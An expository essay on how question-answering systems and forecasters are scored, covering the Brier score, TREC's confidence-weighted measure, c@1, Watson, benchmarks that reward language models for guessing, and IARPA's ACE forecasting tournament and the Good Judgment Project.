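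Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Weather forecasters had worked on measuring it long before TREC. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure now called the Brier score. For questions with two outcomes, its usual modern form is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and xᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. In the example, the first system scores (0.01² + 0.98²)/2, or 0.48, and the second scores (0.49² + 0.02²)/2, or 0.12.

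The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score on one question is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p.

A measure can look reasonable and still reward a system for misstating its confidence. *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011) describes one such measure, K1, which was used in a 2004 European pilot test. Each system attaches a confidence s between 0 and 1 to each answer, then gains s if the answer is right and loses s if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected gain is ps − (1 − p)s, or (2p − 1)s. A system that is 60% sure therefore does best by claiming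 100%, and one that is 40% sure does best by claiming 0%. A developer who optimised for K1 would be training the system to exaggerate.

Calibration is also different from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The table compares three invented systems that each get five of ten questions right. When a system gives several answers the same probability, the confidence-weighted score is the average over every possible ordering of those answers.

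| System | Stated probabilities and results | Brier score | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all ten, five right | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on five, all right; 60% on five, all wrong | 0.185 | 0.82 |
| C | 80% on five, four right; 20% on five, one right | 0.16 | 0.69 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help in choosing which answers to trust. System B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, though its probabilities are too high for the wrong answers and a little low for the right ones. System C is calibrated and separates the two fairly well. C has the best Brier score, while B has the best confidence-weighted score.

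The 2002 ordering has some merit. If B's pattern held up on new questions, its developers could replace 90% with 100% and 60% with 0%, and B would be nearly perfect. Relabelling A's probabilities would not help, because they are all the same. But a person using B before that correction would put too much trust in five wrong answers.

### What replaced the 2002 measure

TREC used the confidence-weighted score for one year. From 2003, the main measure for factoid questions was accuracy, and systems no longer had to rank their answers by confidence. NIST still included unanswerable questions, thirty of them in 2003 according to its *2003 QA Main Task*, and reported NIL precision and recall.

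The new format is one likely reason. NIST's *Proceedings* for 2003 describes a main task with factoid, list and definition questions. NIST scored each type separately and then combined the scores. A single ranking of every response no longer suited the test, and accuracy was easy to combine with the other scores.

The old measure also had a technical weakness. Peñas and Rodrigo objected that answers at the top of the ranking supplied almost all of its value. A response at rank j contributes to the share correct at every rank from j to N, the number of questions, so its weight is (1/N) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N). With 500 questions, the first response has about 3,400 times the weight of the last. Getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.014, about seven times as much as a wrong answer does under plain accuracy. A disagreement between assessors about an answer near the top therefore affected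 the score much more than one lower down. Voorhees found that rankings of systems by this measure were slightly less consistent between assessors than rankings by accuracy, though stable enough to use.

Teufel wrote in 2007 that researchers considered accuracy "fully appropriate" for evaluating question answering. Peñas and Rodrigo disagreed. They argued that accuracy encourages systems to answer every question, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, and that developers therefore had little reason to build components that check candidate answers. They thought such components could also raise accuracy. Most systems found passages, then extracted candidate answers, then ranked them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. A system can search again when it recognises a bad candidate.

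The replacement they proposed, c@1, gives partial credit for leaving a question unanswered:

c@1 = (1/n) × (n_right + n_unanswered × n_right/n)

Under c@1, an unanswered question earns credit equal to the system's overall accuracy. In a 2009 European test of 500 questions, one system got 237 right and 156 wrong and left 107 unanswered. Another answered all 500, getting 236 right and 264 wrong. Both accuracies round to 0.47, but c@1 is 0.58 for the first system and 0.47 for the second.

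Peñas and Rodrigo preferred this to giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer. They showed that that scheme ranks systems the same way as counting half of each system's unanswered questions as correct, however poor the system, which they considered arbitrary. They also rejected scoring only the questions a system answered, because a system could then get a perfect score by answering one question correctly and leaving the rest blank.

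Under c@1, the first system could still raise its expected score by guessing on one more question, as long as its chance of being right was above about 39%. That threshold may be too low for an analyst and too high for someone playing a pub quiz, and no formula can set the right one without accounting for how serious a mistake would be.

### Watson

On the US quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a contestant who answers wrongly loses the amount that a right answer would have won. If p is the chance of being right, and the other players are ignored, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above 50%. IBM's Watson, which beat two of the show's champions in February 2011, had to decide within seconds whether to answer.

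Watson grew partly out of work for AQUAINT, the intelligence agencies' question answering program. AQUAINT partly funded PIQUANT, an IBM system that ran several methods of answering the same question in parallel and combined the results. NIST's record of the 2002 test includes PIQUANT. David Ferrucci, Jennifer Chu-Carroll, John Prager and Christopher Welty helped build PIQUANT and later worked on Watson.

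They also signed the report of the 2008 workshop at which researchers criticised TREC. In it, Ferrucci and colleagues proposed "confidence accuracy", the probability that a system "is right about being right", as one dimension for comparing tests. They rated TREC low on it because a system could excel there without estimating its confidence well, except in the one year of the confidence-weighted score. They rated *Jeopardy!* highest of the tests they considered. They also noted that a program that uses a question answering system as a component depends heavily on the system's confidence scores, because no person checks the answers.

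PIQUANT was a poor starting point for playing *Jeopardy!*. According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), an adapted version got 47% right when it answered only the 5% of clues it was most confident about, and 13% right when it answered every clue. Winning players typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Watson's builders added many programs to score the evidence for each candidate answer, and trained statistical models on old clues to combine those scores into one probability.

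The links to AQUAINT through people and funding are documented. The evidence that the scoring idea also came from AQUAINT is weaker. Ferrucci and colleagues mentioned the 2002 measure by name, but the game's penalty for wrong answers would have forced any serious entrant to estimate confidence anyway.

### "I don't know" in current tests

Researchers who test language models have also studied both missing answers and confidence. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the SQuAD reading test, and systems had to recognise when the paragraph contained no answer. Like NIL, this is a claim about a text rather than about the system's own knowledge.

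For the second kind, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can worsen its calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI grouped the model's answers to a multiple-choice exam by the probability the model gave them, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share of answers that were correct. The average gap rose from 0.007 before the final stages of training to 0.074 afterwards.

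OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) is closer to TREC's factoid test. It has 4,326 short questions and provides no documents to search. A language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right, got 61% wrong and declined 1%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, got 36% wrong and declined 35%.

SimpleQA's summary score is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It works out as:

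F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

GPT-4o's summary score on SimpleQA, F, was 0.38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.35, although Claude was right more often when it attempted an answer. One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the denominator of F and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises F whenever p is more than half of F. GPT-4o could therefore expect to gain from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. SimpleQA provides the information needed to judge a model's caution, but its summary score encourages models to guess even when they are probably wrong.

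In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that such incentives help to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. They found that most of the influential benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has an expected value of:

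p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and at 90% it loses 9. Kalai and colleagues mention as precedents human exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, such as India's engineering entrance exam. They also argue that extra tests for hallucination will not be enough while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

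OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it is uncertain how much of the problem it explains. Developers compete on benchmark scores, but they can also train for caution even when it lowers accuracy by a point or two, as with the second model. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, before anyone scores its answers.

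Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adds a point for a right answer on its AA-Omniscience benchmark, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Peñas and Rodrigo had called this rule arbitrary. In results from early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 88% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, did so about 50% of the time. Accuracy changed little, and the newer model was declining questions that the older one would have got wrong.

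This benchmark measures the decision to answer, whereas Humanity's Last Exam has models state their confidence as a percentage. Its organisers published their paper in *Nature* in January 2026. On their measure of the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, GPT-4o's error was 89 percentage points and GPT-5's was 50. Developers have released much stronger models since. The organisers also removed questions that leading models could answer, which inflates the errors. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would still look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong, and later models probably share some of the same weaknesses.

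### The case for plain accuracy

NIST had published the lesson by 2003, but TREC stopped applying it to its main score that year. Many later evaluators did not use it either, so by the definition used here it was lost, at least from headline scores. It remained in use in smaller tests and supplementary figures. Kalai and colleagues' proposal looks like a rediscovery. The precedents they acknowledge are school and university exams, which penalised guessing long before TREC.

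Evaluators had reasons for leaving confidence out of their scores. Accuracy needs no explanation, and scoring by it doesn't require anyone to decide how bad a mistake is. That decision depends on the user, so a doctor and a novelist looking for ideas would choose different penalties for wrong answers. Measures of confidence also create new ways to cheat. Under the Brier score alone, a system could answer every question with nonsense, give each answer a 0% chance of being right, and get a perfect score.

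But accuracy is also easy to game, since a system that guesses blindly on four-option questions gets 25%. It also sets the penalty for mistakes at zero, which suits very few users. And the exact penalty can matter less than the objection suggests. Of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher as soon as a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

Evaluators can avoid choosing a penalty for wrong answers by publishing the shares of questions a system answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer, as SimpleQA does. A hospital can then apply a heavy penalty to the same results and a games company a light one. These shares don't show whether a system's stated probabilities are reliable. To measure that, evaluators have to ask for a probability with every answer and score it with a proper scoring rule. They also have to report accuracy, because a system could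 get a good probability score by giving nonsense answers and assigning them probabilities near zero.

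## Running a forecasting tournament with human forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the organisers score the forecasts later. This makes the tournament an unusually secure held-out test, because nobody can leak or look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. But the organisers have to wait a long time for results, and people sometimes disagree about what happened. IARPA's ACE program ran such a tournament for four seasons between 2011 and 2015, with more than 500 questions.

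### How ACE worked

The call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), sets out the procedure:

1. Every team nominates 50 questions before each season and names the references that will settle them. IARPA chooses about 100 questions a year, from these or its own, and gives all the teams the same ones.
2. Each team recruits its own volunteers. They give a probability for each event and can change it until the question closes.
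3. The team combines its volunteers' probabilities into a single forecast.
4. When a question closes, government evaluators score the team's forecast over the whole period that the question was open.
5. The evaluators compare the team's average score with a control group's.

The teams sent in new forecasts every day, according to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. The control forecast was the plain average of the probabilities given by a separate group that the government had recruited. IARPA chose this control because researchers had found plain averages hard to beat.

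IARPA set its targets as a percentage reduction in the control group's error:

improvement = 1 − (team's average score / control group's average score)

Lower scores are better, so if the control group scored 0.40, a team needed 0.32 to reach a 20% target and 0.20 to reach a 50% target. A month before the call, Jason Matheny, who managed the program for IARPA, had shown prospective teams a more ambitious draft in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010).

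| Version | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2010 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 65% or more |
| Call for proposals, June 2010 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 50% or more | None planned |

The draft plan set aside the fifth year for testing the methods on intelligence analysts, with some classified questions. The final plan moved this test to the fourth year.

Five teams took part, and IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists their lead contractors as Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions and the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley's team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It did so well that the other four teams were out of the tournament after the second year, according to *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution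 Weighted Model* by Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues.

### One killing, several possible answers

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. One of ACE's first questions, which opened on 1 September 2011, was whether there would be "a lethal confrontation involving government forces" in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists the question's closing date as 11 December, nearly three weeks before that deadline.

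The date fits the death of a South Korean coast guard officer. The captain of a Chinese fishing boat stabbed him during a raid on illegal fishing, when it was already 12 December in Korea. If this is why the question closed, the answer depended on its wording. One death was enough to make a confrontation lethal, a coast guard is a government force, and no second government had to be involved. A "yes" also required counting the Yellow Sea, where the stabbing took place, as part of the East China Sea, as some geographers do.

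A forecaster who had studied the Chinese navy closely and judged a clash unlikely could therefore have lost to someone who noticed how little it took for the question to resolve as "yes". When IARPA asked again in January 2012, it required the confrontation to be "significant" and marked the word with an asterisk for further definition. That question stayed open until its deadline.

Forecasting sites have continued to post questions about conflict in the South and East China Seas, with tighter rules. One site, Good Judgment Open, belongs to a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Its question *Will there be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea* (2018) required the death of at least one member of either side's military, militia or law enforcement to count as a yes. The site's question for 2017 had required three deaths but counted civilians. The RAND Forecasting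 Initiative instead asks whether Chinese forces will fire on another country's vessel.

| Question | Main conditions | Would the 2011 stabbing count? |
|---|---|---|
| IARPA, September 2011 | Any death in a confrontation involving government forces | Yes, if the Yellow Sea is part of the East China Sea |
| Good Judgment Open, for 2017 | Three deaths in a confrontation between the forces of China and another country | No, because one person died |
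| Good Judgment Open, December 2018 | One death among either side's forces | Only if the fishermen were militia and the Yellow Sea counts |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Chinese forces fire on a vessel in the South China Sea | No, because nobody fired and it was a different sea |

RAND's rules are the most thorough. A shot counts only if its intent is lethal or disputed, so warning shots don't count. The rules also exclude water cannon, rubber bullets and ramming, and they use an international standard to define the boundaries of the sea. This leaves much less to argue about. But if a Chinese ship rammed a Philippine boat and drowned the crew, the answer would still be "no", even though most people who consulted the forecast would want to know about that risk.

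### Averaging over the days

ACE used Brier's original score, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", and is therefore twice the score given by the usual modern formula. It runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Evaluators computed the score for each day, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event doesn't happen. Three forecasters begin by giving "no" a 60% chance, which scores 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32 a day. All three finish at 90%, which scores 0.02 a day, but they take different routes:

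| Forecaster | Probability of "no" | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% for two days, then 90% for eight | 0.08 |
| Late | 60% for eight days, then 90% for two | 0.26 |
| Hasty | 60% for two days, 10% for six, then 90% for two | 1.04 |

Early and Late made the same two forecasts, but Late's error is more than three times as large. This suits intelligence work, where an earlier warning is more useful. Moving early in the wrong direction greatly increases the error, because each day at 10% adds 1.62 to Hasty's total.

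Averaging over days has a less obvious flaw when a question can close early, as the one on the China seas did. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on day 10 of a 100-day question, and can't happen on any other day. If it happens, the question closes, and the first ten days make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only a tenth of the score, and the forecaster can safely say 0% for the other 90 days. The best probability q to report during the first ten days is the one that minimises:

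0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × 0.1 × q²

The minimum is at q = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% does best by reporting 71%. The Brier score is proper for a single forecast, but not for an average over days when the number of days depends on the outcome. Organisers can fix this by counting the days between an early closure and the original deadline as perfect forecasts.

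IARPA had ruled out methods that encouraged people to misreport their beliefs, but its own scoring also encouraged this. The effect on ACE was probably small, because most of the questions that Moore and colleagues list ran to their deadlines and few volunteers would have done the calculation needed to exploit the scoring. The problem could matter more when prizes are at stake. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how sites' scores and rewards can mislead forecasters.

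### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The Good Judgment Project used the tournament to run experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two seasons and 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests to join. They received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

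In the first season, 1,593 people gave probabilities directly, and another 653 traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The researchers randomly assigned the first group to nine conditions of about 177 people each. Some had no training, some learned to imagine and compare scenarios, and some learned about probability. The probability lesson took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and watch for overconfidence. Within each type of training, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25.

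Probability training worked better than scenario training, which worked better than no training. Teams did better than people who could only see others' forecasts, who did better than people working alone.

For the second season, the researchers kept the most successful conditions, with slightly more than 200 people in each. They also took the 60 best forecasters from the first season, about the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams of 12. These were the "superforecasters". The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

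| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training alone reduced error by about 8%, working in a team by 18%, and both together by 28%. Superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained people working alone. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues also compared scores question by question. The main effects held in that comparison and under two other proper scoring rules.

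The results for training and teams are strong evidence of cause and effect because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites a later study in which training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6% to 11% in all four seasons.

The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret because the researchers selected these people for their accuracy and then put them in teams with other excellent forecasters. No comparable group of top forecasters stayed in ordinary teams, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their talent from the effect of their teammates. Luck played some part in the selection, but evidently not a large one. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the group moved back towards the average in its second season, and Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock's book, reports that about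 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

### Combining the forecasts

The project still had to turn hundreds of probabilities into one. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, describe three adjustments to a plain average. They gave more weight to people who had done well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. They reduced the weight of old forecasts, so that a forecast lost most of its influence within days. Then they pushed the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. If p is the average, the new forecast is:

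pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1 nothing changes, and larger values push harder. The best values in the first season were between 3 and 4.

Extremizing can correct an average forecast that is too close to 50% because some forecasters lack information that others have. Suppose half the volunteers know enough to say 90%, and the other half know nothing and say 50%. The average is 70%, which is too low because it gives the uninformed forecasts equal weight. With a = 3, the formula raises 70% to about 93%. If everybody had the same information and said 70%, though, this adjustment would make the forecast overconfident. It lowers the expected Brier score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 81% of the time, which is the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one.

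Ungar and colleagues found that, of the three adjustments, extremizing helped most and using the test results helped least. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought later data showed that extremizing's success in the tournament had been a fluke. That may be too harsh, since the project used some form of it for four years and kept winning. But the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps, so an amount that suits one crowd could badly distort another's combined forecast.

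### How large was the improvement?

Accounts of the final margin differ. IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day* puts the project's improvement over benchmark methods at more than 50%, and the government case study puts it at about 70%. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's figures of 60% for the first year and 78% for the second. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives "as much as 60%", but relative to the project's own control group rather than the government's. By any of these figures, the project easily passed IARPA's first-year target and reached the 50% target ahead of schedule.

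Some of the margin came from recruitment. Ungar and colleagues acknowledged that the project's own untreated volunteers were a better, or at least keener, group than the other control group, and the plain average of their forecasts had a lower error. The case study reports that the other four teams had trouble finding and keeping enough people. ACE therefore compared whole operations, including recruitment, so a win didn't prove that a team's mathematics was better. IARPA corrected this in its next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, by randomly assigning volunteers to teams.

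*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86.2% of the project's daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. That figure needs a baseline, because many ACE questions were about whether a leader would fall or a treaty would be signed within a few months, and usually nothing happened. Someone who always predicted no change would also have been right much of the time.

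Outsiders found it difficult to check any of this. A 2016 LessWrong post, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, asked who the teams were, how many control groups there were, and what each team scored each year, and called such basic details "oddly elusive". Names caused some of the confusion, because Tetlock referred to rivals from Michigan and MIT, while IARPA's list has contractors such as Draper and Jacobs. There still appears to be no full public table of scores by team and year. Most of what is known about the winning margin comes from the winners, whereas TREC published every entrant's results.

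### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about ACE is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. David Ignatius made it public in a November 2013 Washington Post column, attributing it to an unnamed participant in the project. The comparison was classified. In his book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock cited the newspaper rather than the data, and added that he would make "a big reputational bet" that the superforecasters had won every year in which a comparison was possible.

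Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying at a 2015 seminar that the project had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% to 30%. The traders in that market were professional analysts with classified information. The project was therefore compared with a market price, which combines many traders' opinions, rather than with the average analyst.

Seth Goldstein and colleagues later published a comparison with the internal market on 139 questions. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues cite this study for the statement that intelligent lay people could be 30% more accurate than professional analysts.

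The study by Goldstein and colleagues doesn't support the popular version of the claim. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, calls that version a common misconception and attributes part of the gap to the project's better method of combining forecasts. The review had also described the study as a win for superforecasters, but the wording was corrected after Oliver commented that the winning method drew on thousands of volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best of several methods after seeing the results, which makes the winning method look slightly better than it was.

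Tetlock said that the superforecasters' 30% margin over the analysts' market was about the same as their margin over the project's own market of ordinary volunteers. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, which is striking, even though the analysts had secret information and the volunteers relied on newspapers. Since both groups used the same method, this suggests that most of the 30% came from better selection of forecasters and better arithmetic.

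Neither comparison covers written reports, which are what analysts mainly produce. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to fill this gap in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. Reports seldom give numerical probabilities, so five analysts who hadn't written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. By this measure, the internal market was significantly more accurate than the reports.

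*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) disputed the conclusion. The five readers had also recorded their personal forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. Their estimates of what the reports implied closely followed their own opinions, so it is doubtful that the study measured the reports at all. In Policy Options, Mandel was cautiously optimistic about analysts' accuracy, based on his work with Alan Barnes on Canadian intelligence forecasts. Those forecasts covered different questions from ACE's, so they can't show whether the analysts or ACE's forecasters were more accurate.

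### Objections to scoring forecasts

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many officials at intelligence agencies resisted measuring accuracy and preferred to have reviewers criticise the analysis. Friedman and Zeckhauser, however, argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that without systematic scores, people judge the agencies by a handful of famous failures.

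In ACE's data, forecasts became less accurate when rounded, which is evidence against the common complaint that numbers imply more precision than anyone has. Researchers rounded more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people to seven categories like the ones analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that this worsened the average Brier score by 0.5% for untrained individuals and 6.1% for superforecasters. The median superforecaster's score worsened by only 1.7%, so the loss was unevenly spread among superforecasters.

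A harder problem is that questions with clean answers may not be the ones that matter. A minister wants to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, but the forecasters estimate the probability of a death at sea by December. Tetlock's answer, as Kokotajlo describes it, is to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear on the large one. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which small questions to include and what each answer would imply, and the Brier score doesn't measure the quality of those decisions. Clusters also don't help forecasters predict much further ahead. Tetlock concedes that there is no evidence anyone can forecast politics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

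Tournaments are also poor at measuring skill on rare events. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This was efficient, because near-certainties reveal little about who is skilled, but it left out the unlikely disasters that intelligence agencies most want to foresee. Including them would not have helped much, because measuring skill on them takes too many questions. Suppose each event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. It takes about 400 independent questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error, a usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecasters say 0.1% and 0.3%, it takes about 4,000. ACE had little more than 500 questions in all, and many of them overlapped. Skill did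 carry over between regions and types of question, so people who are accurate about likely events may also be accurate about unlikely ones, but nobody in ACE tested this for events with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Accuracy scores don't measure the quality of explanations. In its call, IARPA asked for reasons no longer than a couple of lines. It planned to test whether users understood the forecasts, with a target of 85% correct answers in the second year and 95% in the third, but not whether the reasons were good. A decision maker who hears only "30%" can't tell which assumption to challenge or what the government could do to change the odds.

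Defenders of tournaments can answer that reviewers under Directive 203 grade the argument but rarely learn whether the conclusion was right. A tournament can show whether people who argue well are also more accurate. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that they are. Top forecasters' written reasons referred more often to comparable past cases and did more to weigh conflicting considerations. This is a correlation, and a fluent writer could imitate both habits without forecasting any better.

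### Forecasting what didn't happen

Policymakers also want to know what difference an action would make. ACE included some conditional questions, such as whether the International Monetary Fund would announce sanctions on Argentina if it first announced that the country had failed to supply adequate economic data. Evaluators can score such a question only if the condition comes true, and even then they don't learn what would have happened otherwise.

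IARPA took up this problem in a later program, FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). A counterfactual forecast is a judgment about how events would have gone if something earlier had been different. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* gives the example of a history in which Hitler was born a girl. Mellers told the magazine that the aim was to help people learn from history. She and Tetlock entered a new team that included some of the superforecasters.

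The program used simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization V, because nobody can rerun real history to check an answer. Evaluators can change one condition in a simulation and run it again many times. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it occurs in 40 of 100 reruns, evaluators can compare the two figures directly, which is impossible for a real event that happens once. They can also generate as many rare events as computing time allows.

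Skill in a game may not carry over to real history, because a simulation has fixed rules that a patient player can learn, and its designers decided in advance which causes could matter. IARPA does not appear to have published overall results from FOCUS, so it is unclear whether any team's methods made people better at counterfactual forecasts, even within the simulations.

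## Scoring AI systems as forecasters

ACE asked its volunteers just over 500 questions in four seasons. An AI system can forecast a thousand overnight, so evaluators need much less time to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. But a language model's training data includes a lot of news, and if the questions are about past events, that data may already contain the answers.

### People with statistical models

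IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ended in May 2020, tested whether people and statistical models could forecast better together than people could alone. One of its three teams came from the University of Southern California, according to the university's engineering school, USC Viterbi. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports how that team's system, SAGE, performed in a trial from April to November 2019. Participants forecast the answers to 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November.

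The human forecasters were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team randomly assigned 547 of them to three groups, and IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 others on a separate website. The scores below are Brier scores, where lower is better, rescaled so that zero is average for a question.

| Group | What people saw | People | Average score | Score that the best quarter beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
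| Control | No charts or models | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | Charts of past values, and news | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Models | The same, plus a model's forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | The same, with a model they could adjust | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters a little, but on average both groups that saw one did slightly worse than the control group. Charts and models covered only 177 of the questions, and people in the interactive group rarely used the controls.

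The models were simple, and the best one averaged two standard methods of extending a series of numbers into the future. It beat the average human forecast but not the best combination of human forecasts. SAGE then combined human and model forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to skilled forecasters. In its most accurate version, a model's forecast had the same weight as those of eight average human forecasters on questions with a data series, and four on other questions.

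That version scored 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.3398 for the best method applied to the control group. The difference is about 10%, the same figure IARPA gives for the program's gain over its baseline.

Benjamin and colleagues found that adding the models accounted for only 3% of that gain. Applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group's forecasts alone produced about 31% of the gain, and applying it to both groups' forecasts brought the total to 97%. SAGE's winning version had used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on twice as many people as its competitor. Some of those people had seen model forecasts, which may have improved their own. On questions with a strong model, combined forecasts from people who had seen its forecasts were 6% better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

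There is better evidence that models can replace missing people. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the combined forecast included a model. For an agency with more questions than analysts, that may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

### Language models and past events

Four SAGE researchers also worked on ForecastQA (2021), one of the first forecasting tests for language models. Crowdworkers wrote its roughly 10,000 questions from news articles, and systems could read only articles from before the event. Autocast followed in 2022, with questions from public forecasting tournaments and a news archive sorted by date. Systems did much worse than people on both tests. In 2023, researchers entered GPT-4 in a live tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and its forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

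Evaluators like to test models on past events because they can score the forecasts immediately. To avoid events the model may have learned about in training, they usually ask only about those after its knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. That date can be wrong, and later stages of training can add newer information.

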